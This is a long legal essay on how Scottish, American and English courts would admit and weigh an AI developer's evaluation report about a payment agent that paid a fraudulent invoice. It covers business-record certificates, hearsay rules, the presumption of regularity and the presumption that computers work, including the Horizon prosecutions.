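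The developer can also avoid sending a witness to introduce the report. Under section 5, an officer of a business can sign a certificate stating that a document belongs to its records, and the court may then receive the statements in it without oral evidence. "Document" includes devices that store data, so this could cover the test logs as well as the report. The officer certifies only where the document came from and doesn't need to have seen the tests. The court can refuse to accept the certificate in place of a witness if the firm shows good reason to question one.

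Section 7 could be even more convenient for the developer. An officer can give evidence that a particular statement does not appear in the company's records, whether or not the company produces them. The developer's compliance manager could therefore swear that the files contain no record of a failed payment test. That evidence would be admissible, though a judge might give it little weight if the developer withheld the files.

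These provisions leave two difficulties with the report's contents. "Statement" includes a statement of opinion only if the person could have given that opinion in court, so a claim that the agent was "safe for unattended payments" would need an author with the right expertise. The total of zero bad payments probably began as the output of an automated grader, which is not a person's statement, and the hearsay rules do not settle how far a judge should trust it.

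A party that bases its claim on a document must normally produce the original or a certified copy. The lender Prestige Finance sued over a defaulted loan with plain copies of its documents and no witness, and won partly because the borrower, Mr McLeod, had walked out of the hearing. Pinsent Masons' *Scottish courts not softening stance on 'best evidence' rule for digital age* reports that when Mr McLeod later tried to have the judgment set aside, Lord Tyre refused but said that the first court should not have granted the judgment. The rule may apply less strictly to the developer, which would be using its report as evidence in its defence. In any case, section 6 of the 1988 Act allows the person who made the copy to certify it with a signature.

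### What registration would add to the invoice report

Suppose the developer signs its report before a witness, persuades Registers of Scotland to register it the same afternoon for £20, and is sued in Edinburgh a year later. The court would presume that the developer signed the report. More usefully, it would know that the registered text had been out of the developer's control since that afternoon. The Commission observed that the risk of swapped pages comes before registration, which here would be a period of a few hours. The register would also give the court independent evidence that the report existed before the loss, even if the court doubted the date beside the signature.

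If the developer found an error a fortnight later, as OpenAI did with the health scores in its Astra card, it could not correct the registered text and would have to register a second report. Staff generally do not cross-reference entries, so someone who obtained an extract of the first report might never learn about the second.

As with a French constat, the developer could also register only its most flattering run. The court would decide from the evidence whether the tests ran as described and whether the grader counted correctly, with no presumption on either side. The developer would probably still want to call one of its engineers to testify.

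## How public and company records enter evidence in United States courts

A Scottish judge could read the developer's report and decide how far to believe it, but an American judge might have to keep it from the jury, because federal courts still apply the rule against hearsay in civil cases. To prove something with a document, a party must show that the document is authentic and that the hearsay rule either doesn't apply or has an exception that covers it. These requirements are in separate articles of the Federal Rules of Evidence (as of December 2024), and many states have similar rules.

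Authentication and the hearsay rule are separate requirements, and meeting one does not satisfy the other. In *United States v. Harper* (2024), prosecutors used a letter from an Indian tribe to prove tribal enrolment, which helped to establish federal jurisdiction. The tribal official who wrote the letter testified that it was genuine, and the defendant did not dispute this on appeal. The appeals court still overturned the conviction, because the letter was hearsay and did not qualify as a business record. *Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 902* (2025), a letter from the Federal Public Defender for the District of Nevada to the committee that drafts the rules, discusses the case.

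### Documents that need no witness

The ordinary standard for authenticity is low. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the party claims, and testimony from a witness who recognises it is usually enough. Rule 902 removes this requirement for a list of self-authenticating documents.

Rule 902(1) covers public documents that carry a signature and what appears to be the seal of the United States, a state, a town or one of their agencies. Foreign public documents can also qualify, usually with a certificate from a diplomat or consul, so an American court could accept a French notary's deed as genuine without hearing from the notary.

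A private company can authenticate a record with a certificate under Rule 902(11). The person who keeps the records, or another qualified person, certifies that the record meets the main conditions of the hearsay exception for business records, so the certificate also helps with the hearsay requirement. The company must give its opponent written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. Prosecutors failed to give that notice in *United States v. Wood* (2024), another tribal enrolment case, and lost the conviction on appeal.

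Two further rules, in force since 2017, deal with electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers a record generated by an electronic process or system, if a qualified person certifies that the process or system produces an accurate result. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that this rule combines an older method of authenticating machine output with the certificate used for business records. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data. The certifier normally confirms that a copy matches the original by comparing their hash values, which are short strings calculated from the contents of a file. The developer's engineer could certify the test logs under Rule 902(13) and a copy of them under Rule 902(14), without appearing in court.

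The firm could still object that the logs are wrong. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, points out that a certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but not reliability. The committee, which Judge Furman chairs, is also studying a proposed Rule 707 on the reliability of AI output offered without an expert. Courts don't always separate authenticity from reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on 19 federal opinions from 2020 to 2026, includes a Mississippi case in which the court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. An engineer might hesitate to certify that an automated grader "produces an accurate result", which is what the firm wants to dispute.

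Self-authentication is also weaker than the Scottish presumption. It lets a document into evidence without a witness, but the firm can still bring evidence of forgery, and the jury can reject the document. The developer's report is unlikely to be hard to authenticate. The firm may have downloaded it from the developer's website, and the logo on the cover might be enough under Rule 902(7), which covers trade labels.

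### Which bodies get this status

Rule 902(1) makes the sealed documents of a small American town self-authenticating, but it does not list Indian tribes, so the Navajo Nation's sealed documents do not qualify. In 2013 the drafting committee rejected a proposal to add tribes. A federal judge in Oklahoma revived the idea in 2024, and on 7 May 2026 the committee voted 8–1 to publish an amendment for comment.

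According to Furman, the committee saw no reason to treat tribes differently from the other governments on the list. Supporters argued that the change would respect tribal sovereignty and save tribal officials long journeys to court. The committee had written to all of the more than 570 federally recognised tribes, but only eight replied, all in favour.

The committee's federal public defender, whose office had set out its reasons in the 2025 letter, cast the dissenting vote. The letter quotes the original justification for Rule 902(1), that forgery is a crime and "detection is fairly easy and certain", but the defenders doubted that this held for tribal documents. Many tribes have no public-records law, and their sovereign immunity may protect their files from a subpoena, so a defence lawyer might have no way to investigate whether a sealed document is genuine. Tribes also cannot prosecute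 non-Indians for forging their documents. Record-keeping varies widely among tribes. The Hocak Nation now teaches other tribes how to manage records, but it had no such programme before 1993, and its first records manager had to search pest-infested basements.

The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) opened the amendment to public comment on 14 August. Comments close on 15 February 2027, and the change could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. The note to the amendment limits its scope to authenticity and confirms that parties can still contest authenticity at trial.

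The majority treated the status as something that comes with being a government. A town does not have to show that it keeps good files before a court accepts its seal, and under this approach an AI developer could not get onto the list by keeping better files. The defenders' approach would give the developer a better chance, since it depends on practical matters such as whether an opponent can obtain the underlying records. A court can order a developer to hand over its logs but may be unable to order a tribe to hand over its records.

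### Public records and official findings

The drafters' introductory note in *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) lists perception, memory and narration as factors in weighing testimony. Cross-examination tests all three. If the developer's engineer testifies, the firm's lawyer can ask what she saw during the tests, how well she remembers it, and whether "no payments to unverified accounts" is a fair description. The lawyer can't cross-examine a report, so the hearsay rule generally excludes it.

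Rule 803(8) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for public offices' records. It covers records of an office's own activities, matters that officials observed under a legal duty to report and, in civil cases, factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. The drafters assumed that officials do their duty properly and are unlikely to remember the details without the record. An opponent can still keep a record out by showing that its sources or other circumstances make it untrustworthy.

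The US Supreme Court interpreted "factual findings" broadly in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy training plane had crashed, killing the instructor and her student. Their families sued the manufacturer, blaming a loss of engine power. The Navy's investigator had written that it was almost impossible to determine exactly what happened, but that pilot error was the most probable cause. The families argued that this was an opinion, not a finding of fact. The Court held that an investigator's conclusions are admissible if they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. It did not decide whether legal conclusions in such reports are admissible.

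To judge whether an investigative report is trustworthy, courts consider how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone had a motive to slant the result. An Italian court would strongly protect an inspector's direct checks from challenge, but would protect the inspector's interpretation much less. The American rule admits both, but the jury may reject either.

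The developer cannot use this exception for its own report, because it is not a public office. If a statute required it to file the report with one, a certified copy would be self-authenticating under Rule 902(4), but the statements in it would still be the developer's hearsay. If a government institute tested the agent itself under legal authority, a court could admit its report, possibly including its opinion on whether the agent handled payments safely. If the institute instead relied on figures from the developer, those figures would need their own hearsay exception under Rule 805, and the lack of independent testing might also make the findings untrustworthy. METR's review of Mythos 5.1, which relied heavily on information from Anthropic, would raise the same problem even if METR were a public body.

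### Business records

Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, is the developer's best chance of getting the report in without a live witness. The developer would have to show that:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the tests;
- the developer kept it in the course of a regular activity;
- making such records was a regular practice.

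A witness or a certificate can establish these points. The firm can then have the report excluded by showing that the source of the information, or the way the developer prepared the report, indicates a lack of trustworthiness. The drafters trusted business records because companies make them habitually, check them systematically and depend on them in their work, which gives companies a reason to keep them accurate.

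The business records exception covers opinions as well as events, and developers that test every model before release can probably show a regular practice. It could be harder to show that the report was made near the time of the tests, because engineers may have recorded each result immediately while another team wrote the report weeks later and chose which results to include. The developer could offer the raw logs instead. As in Scotland, automatic logs are not hearsay because they are not a person's statement, but the developer might then need an expert to explain them and defend the grader.

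### *Palmer v. Hoffman*

A railroad's accident report is the classic example of a business record that a court did not trust. In 1940, a train hit a car at a Massachusetts level crossing, injuring Hoffman and killing his wife. Two days later, the engineer driving the train gave a signed statement to a railroad superintendent and a state official. He died before the trial, so the railroad offered the statement in place of his testimony. A federal statute already allowed courts to admit records made in the regular course of business, and the railroad said it regularly took such statements after accidents.

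In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a railroad engineer's statement about an accident. Justice Douglas distinguished accident reports from payrolls, accounts and bills of lading, which a railroad needs to run its trains. He wrote that accident reports were mainly used "in litigating, not in railroading". If making such reports regularly were enough to admit them, he reasoned, any company could routinely record its own version of every accident and use it in court. The appeals court had described the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark, who dissented from that court's decision, replied that hardly any grocer's account book would pass that test.

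The best argument for treating an AI evaluation report like a payroll, rather than like the engineer's statement, is that the developer needs the tests to build the product. Its staff use the results to decide whether to release the agent, which safeguards to add and what to tell customers, so wrong figures would mislead the developer itself. The engineer was describing an accident that people might blame him for. In the invoice case, no loss had occurred when the developer signed its report, and the people who ran the tests had no particular claim to defend against. An appeals court relied on a similar point in *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), where it allowed a railroad to use its own accident reports. The employees who wrote them had not been involved in the accident, and federal law required the railroad to report accidents every month.

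The firm's best reply is that the developer needs tests but does not need a polished, signed report to run its business. Companies know that customers, regulators and future claimants will read these documents. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a company may carefully control what it lets others publish. Justice Douglas's worry also applies quite directly, because a developer could set up a routine for producing favourable reports and then cite the routine as a reason to admit them. A signature could even weaken the developer's position. If internal emails show that the developer signed its reports so that courts would presume them true, the firm can argue that the reports were made for litigation.

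The developer probably has the stronger argument on test results that its staff used before release, and the firm on passages written to show that the agent is safe. A judge could admit the table recording 1,000 tasks and exclude the pages written to praise the developer's caution. The firm would have more success with specific evidence, such as earlier runs that the developer left out. A general complaint that the developer wanted good results would be weaker, because most companies, including Judge Clark's grocer, want their records to look good.

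### The same report in each side's hands

If the firm wants to use the report against the developer, it doesn't have to show that the developer made the report promptly, routinely or reliably. Under Rule 801(d)(2), an opposing party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it. The reasoning is roughly that a party has little ground to complain that it couldn't cross-examine itself. In Indiana University's example, a tenant can freely use a landlord's record of a flat's condition against the landlord, but the landlord must first establish that it is a business record to use it itself.

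A report of 1,000 clean tasks could still help the firm, because it may also show that none of the tasks involved a supplier who had changed bank details, or that the developer switched off a safeguard for part of the test. The rule also covers what employees said about their work while employed there, so the firm could use an engineer's message that the grader kept missing bad payments. If the developer reprinted an outside tester's findings and showed that it accepted them, the firm could use those as well.

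An outside tester's employees don't usually speak for the developer, but the firm might still be able to use what they wrote. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has amended Rule 801, effective 1 December 2026. Under the amended rule, if one of those employees testifies that the grader worked well, the firm can use her earlier message saying otherwise as evidence that it did not, even though she didn't write the message under oath.

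If the firm reads out part of the report, the developer can also use Rule 106 to require the introduction of any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time, even over a hearsay objection. In *Beech Aircraft*, the manufacturer's lawyer questioned the instructor's husband about parts of a letter he had written on the crash, and the trial judge stopped the husband's own lawyer from bringing out the rest. The Supreme Court held that this was unfair and that the families should have a new trial.

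An expert for the developer can also rely on an inadmissible report under Rule 703, if other experts in the field would reasonably do so. But the developer can disclose the report to the jury this way only if its value in explaining the expert's opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. Rule 807, the residual exception, covers trustworthy hearsay that is more probative than any other evidence the party can reasonably get. A developer would struggle to use it if its engineers still work there and could testify. The developer could still offer the report only to show what its managers had read before release.

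None of these routes requires the jury to believe the report or shifts any burden to the firm. Either effect would take a presumption, which Rule 301 usually governs in federal civil cases.

### Reports written after the loss

Suppose the developer learns of the £400,000 payment, tests the agent again and reports that the agent refused the fraudulent invoice in 99 of 100 attempts. This case is much closer to *Palmer*, because the developer knows what happened, who might sue and which result would help it. The developer could argue that it investigates every serious failure in order to fix the product, and the argument would be stronger if the report led to engineering changes. But a judge would still have good reason to want the investigator to testify.

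If the agent had instead paid the invoice in 40 of the 100 attempts, the developer would want to withhold the report. It might claim work-product protection, which covers material a party prepares in anticipation of litigation, though the firm can sometimes overcome this by showing a substantial need for the material. The claim would also make it awkward for the developer to offer favourable reports from the same programme as business records, because it would then have to describe the programme as routine rather than as preparation for a lawsuit.

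The developer might also cite Rule 407, which bars a claimant from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect. A new requirement that the agent confirm every change of bank details would normally count as such an improvement. Several federal appeals courts have held that an investigation into what went wrong does not count as one, even if it leads to an improvement.

Even if the developer signed its report before the firm's £400,000 loss, it could have written the report with another customer's claim in mind. A developer may have thousands of customers, and one of them may already have been threatening to sue over a similar fraud. The firm would want to know about that dispute before accepting that the report was routine.

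## The presumption of regularity for official acts

American hearsay rules let a jury read an official report, but they don't require anyone to believe it. The presumption of regularity is an older and stronger rule, under which a court assumes that public officials carried out their duties properly until someone brings good evidence that they did not. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets It Right* explains that courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of how it reached a decision, what record it relied on and why it decided as it did.

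### From a Latin maxim to "clear evidence"

Lawyers often express the idea in Latin as *omnia praesumuntur rite esse acta*, meaning that everything is presumed to have been done rightly. English courts have long used the maxim to avoid requiring pointless proof. If a man had publicly acted as a constable or magistrate, they presumed that he had been properly appointed, and a defendant could not delay the case by demanding the letter of appointment. Scottish lawyers use a slightly different version, *omnia rite et solemniter acta praesumuntur*, which adds that the act had the proper formalities. The maxim is especially useful for old transactions, where nobody can now prove every step. But the presumption has limits. In 1704, Lord Saline's claim failed despite a register official's signed extract.

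The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). The government had seized enemy patents under a First World War statute, and a delegate of the President had authorised their private sale to the Chemical Foundation. The government later sued to undo the sales as unauthorised and fraudulent. It argued that others had misled the delegate, who had not known important facts. Two lower courts had already rejected its evidence for this, and the Supreme Court would not re-examine it. The Court also held that the presumption supported the delegate's orders, so judges would not review the reasons stated in them or the facts behind those reasons. The government therefore lost partly because the courts presumed that its own officials had acted properly.

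Later courts adopted the case's test, presuming that officials did their duty "in the absence of clear evidence to the contrary". In *United States v. Barry* (1933), the agreed facts did not mention whether Barry had received the written notice about insurance premiums that the army had to give every departing soldier. A federal appeals court applied the test and presumed that he had, because giving him the notice was an official's duty.

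### Accurate records and true statements

Officials often write down what other people tell them. Suppose an authentic police report states that a witness saw a red car. The record is accurate if the witness said "red", even if the car was blue. Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* (2016) notes that lawyers can use "accuracy" to mean only that an official recorded a statement correctly, whether or not the statement is true. This ambiguity caused trouble in the cases of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, where the government asked judges to presume that its intelligence reports were accurate.

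Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, was one of those detainees. The Pakistani military had seized him near the Afghan border in late 2001. According to an American report on an early interview, Latif said that a man named Ibrahim had recruited him for jihad, and that the Taliban had trained him and put him on the front line north of Kabul. Latif denied belonging to the Taliban. He said that he had travelled to get treatment for head injuries from a car accident, and that the interviewers had misunderstood him or attributed someone else's words to him. In 2010 a district judge granted his petition for habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention. The judge seriously doubted that the report reflected Latif's words, found no corroboration for the incriminating parts and thought Latif's account was plausible.

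In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set that decision aside by two votes to one and sent the case back. Judge Brown held that the district judge should have presumed that the report recorded Latif's words correctly. Until then, most district judges had presumed only that such reports were authentic. Brown distinguished the source of a report from the official who writes it, and applied the presumption only to the official's work. A court could still find that the source had lied or spoken under coercion.

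Brown based the presumption on comity, the respect that one branch of government owes another. On this view, judges can trust an office's records without knowing how the office works. In an earlier case, her court had presumed a foreign tax receipt reliable without claiming to know how the foreign authority produced it. She added that the interviewers had a strong incentive to get the information right, because they wanted it to prevent attacks and had not expected to use it in court. The developer in the invoice case would make much the same argument about tests that its staff relied on before release.

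Latif then had to show that the report was wrong, but Brown did not decide how strong his evidence had to be. Courts had required "clear and specific evidence" in a tax case and "clear and convincing evidence" in a habeas case, but had accepted less in some disputes over access to government records. She thought Latif would fail even if he had to show only that an error was more likely than not. Latif relied partly on a muddled passage about an earlier trip to Jordan. According to the report, he had gone there with an injured friend for treatment of "his hand", but medical records showed that a Jordanian hospital had admitted Latif himself for a head injury. Brown replied that a note-taker could easily have misheard "head" as "hand", and that this mistake did not undermine several detailed statements about the Taliban.

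The distinction between recording and truth gave Latif little protection, because all three judges agreed that his detention was lawful if he had said what the report attributed to him. Brown maintained that the presumption did not settle the case by itself, and that detainees could also use it for government records that helped them. The blog post *Latif*, by emptywheel, objects that she did not give him that benefit for an intake record showing that he was carrying medical papers when captured. Brown did discuss the papers, but she considered them consistent with both stories, since a recruiter could have promised him treatment.

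### Judge Tatel's dissent

Judge Tatel argued that courts apply the presumption only where they have reason to trust the process that produced a document. They presume that the post office delivered a letter or that a clerk accurately recorded a hearing because these processes are open, familiar and usually reliable. State courts make their findings after public hearings, generally with lawyers on both sides. In one case that Brown cited, a probation officer testified about how the office prepared its reports and was cross-examined. The interview report on Latif, however, was produced in "the fog of war by a clandestine method". It had passed through interpreters, and judges had no experience of how often such reports were wrong.

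Tatel was willing to presume that the report was authentic. He would also have let a judge give it some extra weight, because officials had written it in the course of their normal duties, before deciding whether to believe it. Brown answered that the court knew more about this process, from the government's sworn explanations, than it knew about many foreign and state offices whose records it trusted. Tatel replied that nobody had any reason to doubt those offices' records.

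A commentator at Lawfare, a website on national security law, thought Tatel had the better argument and complained that the rules seemed to have changed once a detainee had won. Tatel's account fits the everyday examples better. Comity is a good reason for judges to hesitate before accusing officials of dishonesty, but Latif's complaint was largely about mistakes, and respect for another branch of government does not make its interpreters more accurate.

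Both judges also addressed *Parhat v. Gates*, a 2008 decision in which the same court refused to rely on anonymous, unsupported claims in intelligence documents. The court reasoned that a "rebuttable" presumption cannot really be rebutted if nobody can assess how reliable the evidence is. Brown thought Latif's report contained enough detail to avoid this problem. But the government had not produced the underlying interview notes in the district court, and only later said that it had found them. The firm in the invoice case would face a similar difficulty if it had the developer's report but not the test logs.

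### American judges in 2025 and 2026

During President Trump's second term, judges have had to decide what to do with the presumption when they no longer believe the officials. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 5th edition, 2026) is a running study of such cases in the online journal Just Security. The November 2025 edition (Just Security, 2025) listed over 60 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information or statements, up from over 35 in September. It also listed 26 cases about disobedience of court orders and 68 findings of arbitrary conduct. By March 2026 there were 90 cases involving distrust, according to Jordan Ascher's Just Security essay *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*.

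The news organisation ProPublica used a narrower test, counting cases in which judges criticised government lawyers and explicitly mentioned the presumption. In July 2026 it reported more than 40. About half came from a group of districts, including Washington, D.C., Maryland and Virginia, where Democratic appointees often hear challenges to Trump's actions. The critics also include judges appointed by Trump and George W. Bush. None of these figures is a failure rate. The government often relies on the presumption, and ProPublica reports that it almost always succeeds.

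Some judges found that the evidence rebutted the presumption. Judge Lauren King did so in an immigration detention case in Washington State, citing "numerous factual errors" in the government's filings and its conflicting statements. Her ruling is a fairly ordinary use of the *Chemical Foundation* test, although she gave factual errors more weight than Brown had in *Latif*. A judge in a case about Harvard went further and refused to apply any presumption to conduct "so unusual and therefore irregular on its face".

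Other judges considered the government's conduct elsewhere. In May 2026 Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, blocked the Justice Department's demand for records from a Rhode Island hospital that treats transgender children. She found that prosecutors had withheld information and misrepresented facts, and she agreed with an earlier statement that the presumption "no longer holds" for the department. Judge Christine O'Hearn in New Jersey wrote that repeated violations of court orders had eroded the presumption "in this jurisdiction and across the country". She said she would accept the government's statements of fact only under oath from someone with personal knowledge, as is required of most litigants.

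The Justice Department told ProPublica that it stands behind the "professionalism and good faith" of its attorneys. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui wrote in September 2025 that "the irregular is now the regular", after prosecutors who had failed to get an indictment in his court obtained one elsewhere. The government appealed his order, and the district's chief judge overruled it. *The Legal System Should Not Give Trump the Benefit of the Doubt* (Dennie, 2025) describes a misconduct complaint that the department filed against Chief Judge James Boasberg for telling colleagues that some judges feared the administration would violate court orders. The department argued that the administration was entitled to the presumption of regularity.

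The government's lawyers took the same position in the Supreme Court. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud, and the law allowed him to remove her only "for cause". Justice Kavanaugh expressed concern that a president could search for any misconduct to use as an excuse. Solicitor General John Sauer replied that courts had consistently given presidents the presumption of regularity and should do so even in Kavanaugh's hypothetical.

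In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court left Cook in office on the narrow ground that she had not received proper notice and a chance to respond. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts review a president's reasons deferentially, but that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Justice Thomas dissented, relying on *Chemical Foundation*, and would have presumed that the President's reasons were valid and supported by the facts. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* treats the majority opinion as a rejection of the presumption. Ascher writes that the Court has not ruled on it explicitly since Trump returned to office, which seems the safer reading given the narrow ground of the decision.

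### Office and conduct

Officials receive the presumption by holding office, so the Justice Department did not first have to prove a history of honesty. Under Sauer's argument, holding office would always be enough. The recent rulings show that many judges think officials can lose the presumption through their conduct, and some judges include conduct in other cases. One judge, whom Ascher quotes, wrote that "trust that had been earned over generations has been lost in weeks". If the government had earned this trust, its past conduct was always part of the reason for the presumption. Ascher thinks a future administration might regain the benefit of the doubt, but perhaps only slowly and in part.

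The damage to the presumption is probably uneven. Much of the distrust concerns explanations that officials and their lawyers gave to win a pending case. A judge who doubts a government lawyer's account of why an agency cancelled a grant could still presume that a clerk stamped a form on the correct day.

Suppose a government institute had tested the payment agent in the invoice case and reported no bad payments in 1,000 tasks. A court following Brown might presume that the institute's staff had recorded the results correctly unless the firm produced evidence that they had not. A court following Tatel would first ask how the institute runs its tests and whether outsiders can check them. A new institute with secret methods would probably not qualify for the presumption. If the staff had copied the figure from the developer, even Brown's presumption would cover only the accuracy of the copying.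 Whether the court should also trust the automated grader that produced the figure depends on a separate presumption about machines.

The developer holds no public office, so it could ask a court to trust its report only on the basis of its methods and past conduct. Just Security could count the government's failures because judges had described them in public rulings, but a court judging an AI developer's past conduct might have little more than the corrections the company had chosen to publish.

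## The presumption that computers and measuring devices work

A grading program produced the developer's total of zero bad payments, so a court that trusts the people who wrote the report still has to decide whether to trust the program. English courts presume that a mechanical instrument was in working order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges applied this presumption to speedometers and traffic lights, and later to breath-testing devices and computers. It has worked badly enough for computers that politicians from several parties want to abolish it.

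### Why hearsay rules fit machines badly

American courts usually hold that a machine's own output, like an automatic log, is not hearsay, so the hearsay rule does not exclude it even if nobody has tested it. Furman reports that the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

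An email server only carries a person's words, but a program that reports a DNA match makes a claim of its own, which a party may ask the jury to believe. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that such claims can go wrong in ways that resemble the failings of a human witness. A designer can build in a falsehood, or the program can learn one from its training data. The output can be so terse that people misread it, and the analysis can rest on a poor assumption or a wrong input. Calling the programmer to testify helps only a little, because the programmer may know nothing about the particular result.

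Roth proposes several remedies instead of simply extending the hearsay rule to machines. They include standards for design and operation, disclosure of a program's earlier outputs, and pretrial access so that an opponent can run the program on other inputs. Changing one input at a time is about as close as a lawyer can get to cross-examining software. A 2016 New York murder case showed the need for such remedies when two programs for interpreting mixed DNA samples gave conflicting results on the same evidence. Only one linked the defendant to the victim, and the judge excluded that result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use. The court later acquitted the defendant.

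According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no American rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School would define hearsay to include statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to separate good AI evidence from bad. This might change little for the developer, because if its grader marks every test run as a matter of routine, the developer could argue that the marks are business records, and the firm would again have to argue about whether they are trustworthy.

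### Section 69 and its repeal

England first dealt with computer evidence by requiring proof that the computer worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), barred a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it unless the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the document's production or accuracy.

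The House of Lords, then the highest court, made this requirement fairly easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, it let a store detective who understood the shop's tills vouch for the till rolls. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), the clock on a breath-testing device was more than an hour wrong, but the judges accepted the alcohol reading because the clock did not affect it. Lord Hoffmann remarked that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly.

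The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in the same year. It thought section 69 did not address the most common source of error, people entering the wrong data, and it accepted an academic's view that most other errors were easy to detect. Computers were becoming too complicated for a witness to certify, and someone who had only received a printout from another company's computer could not certify it at all. The section was also inconsistent, because it applied to a printout offered in evidence but not to the same printout if an expert had relied on it.

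The Commission accepted the old presumption about instruments. Under the rule it described, the prosecution would have to prove that a computer had been working only if there was evidence that it might not have been, and would then have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The accused therefore had a burden of production but not of persuasion. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. A 1995 Act had already removed the separate statutory conditions for computer evidence in civil courts. Computer Weekly notes that the presumption applies in civil cases too, so an English court could apply it to the developer's grader.

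### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as small businesses, had to cover many of the losses that Horizon recorded. If they didn't, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself, as English law allows. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office had prosecuted about 700 of them.

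Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Unlike most defendants, she had an expert, but he could not get much of the data he wanted. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu had documented a bug that could make a branch's accounts disagree with the Post Office's central records, but nobody told the defence.

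Lee Castleton's case is closer to the invoice dispute because it was a civil claim. The Post Office sued him for a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch in Yorkshire. He had rung its helpline 91 times about the problem, and he represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. The judge reasoned in 2007 that Castleton had signed the accounts as the Post Office's agent, so he had to show that they were wrong. He failed, and costs of about £321,000 made him bankrupt. The firm has not signed the developer's report, so that argument would not apply to it, but it would still have to show that somebody else's software had failed.

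It isn't clear how much the presumption itself contributed to these results. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the journalist Nick Wallis's Post Office Scandal website, reports that nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any case against a subpostmaster. Lawyers may not have needed to, since the defendant has to prove that a computer failed if everyone in court assumes it worked because it appeared to.

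Fujitsu held the evidence that could have rebutted the assumption. Its engineers kept a Known Error Log, which described recurring faults and told support staff how to handle them, as well as separate tickets for individual incidents. They could also alter branch data remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. When 555 claimants sued the Post Office together, it at first resisted disclosing the log and questioned whether it was relevant. Mr Justice Fraser had access to the log and thousands of tickets, and in December 2019 he found that Horizon had contained numerous bugs capable of causing false shortfalls and that its original version had not been remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, partly because of the Post Office's failures of disclosure, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

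The Law Commission's version of the presumption required only some evidence that the computer might have been faulty. This is a light burden for a party that can read the error log. Misra could say that money had gone missing for no reason she could find, but theft would explain that as well as a bug would. She needed the log to make a bug the more plausible explanation, or even a credible one.

### The computer scientists' objection

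Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas, all specialists in software or its reliability, criticised the Law Commission's reasoning in a 2020 article, *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*. Their main objection is that software errors often leave no visible sign. A worn part in a mechanical device tends to cause trouble every time the device is used, whereas a software fault may be in the code from the start and cause a failure only when certain conditions coincide. A program can therefore be right millions of times and still be wrong for one Post Office branch on one night. If this objection is right, as Horizon suggests, the fact that a system generally works is weak evidence that it handled a disputed transaction correctly. More testing cannot remove the problem because, as Computer Weekly points out, modern programs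 are too large to test exhaustively.

After a justice minister asked for suggestions, the four worked with the barrister Paul Marshall and others on an alternative. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021) proposed disclosure in two stages. The party relying on a computer would first hand over documents that a well-run organisation should already have, such as its known error log, release notes, records of changes and security audits. If these gave no cause for concern, the court could accept the computer's output without further proof. If the documents were missing, or showed faults that might matter, the party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the record in dispute.

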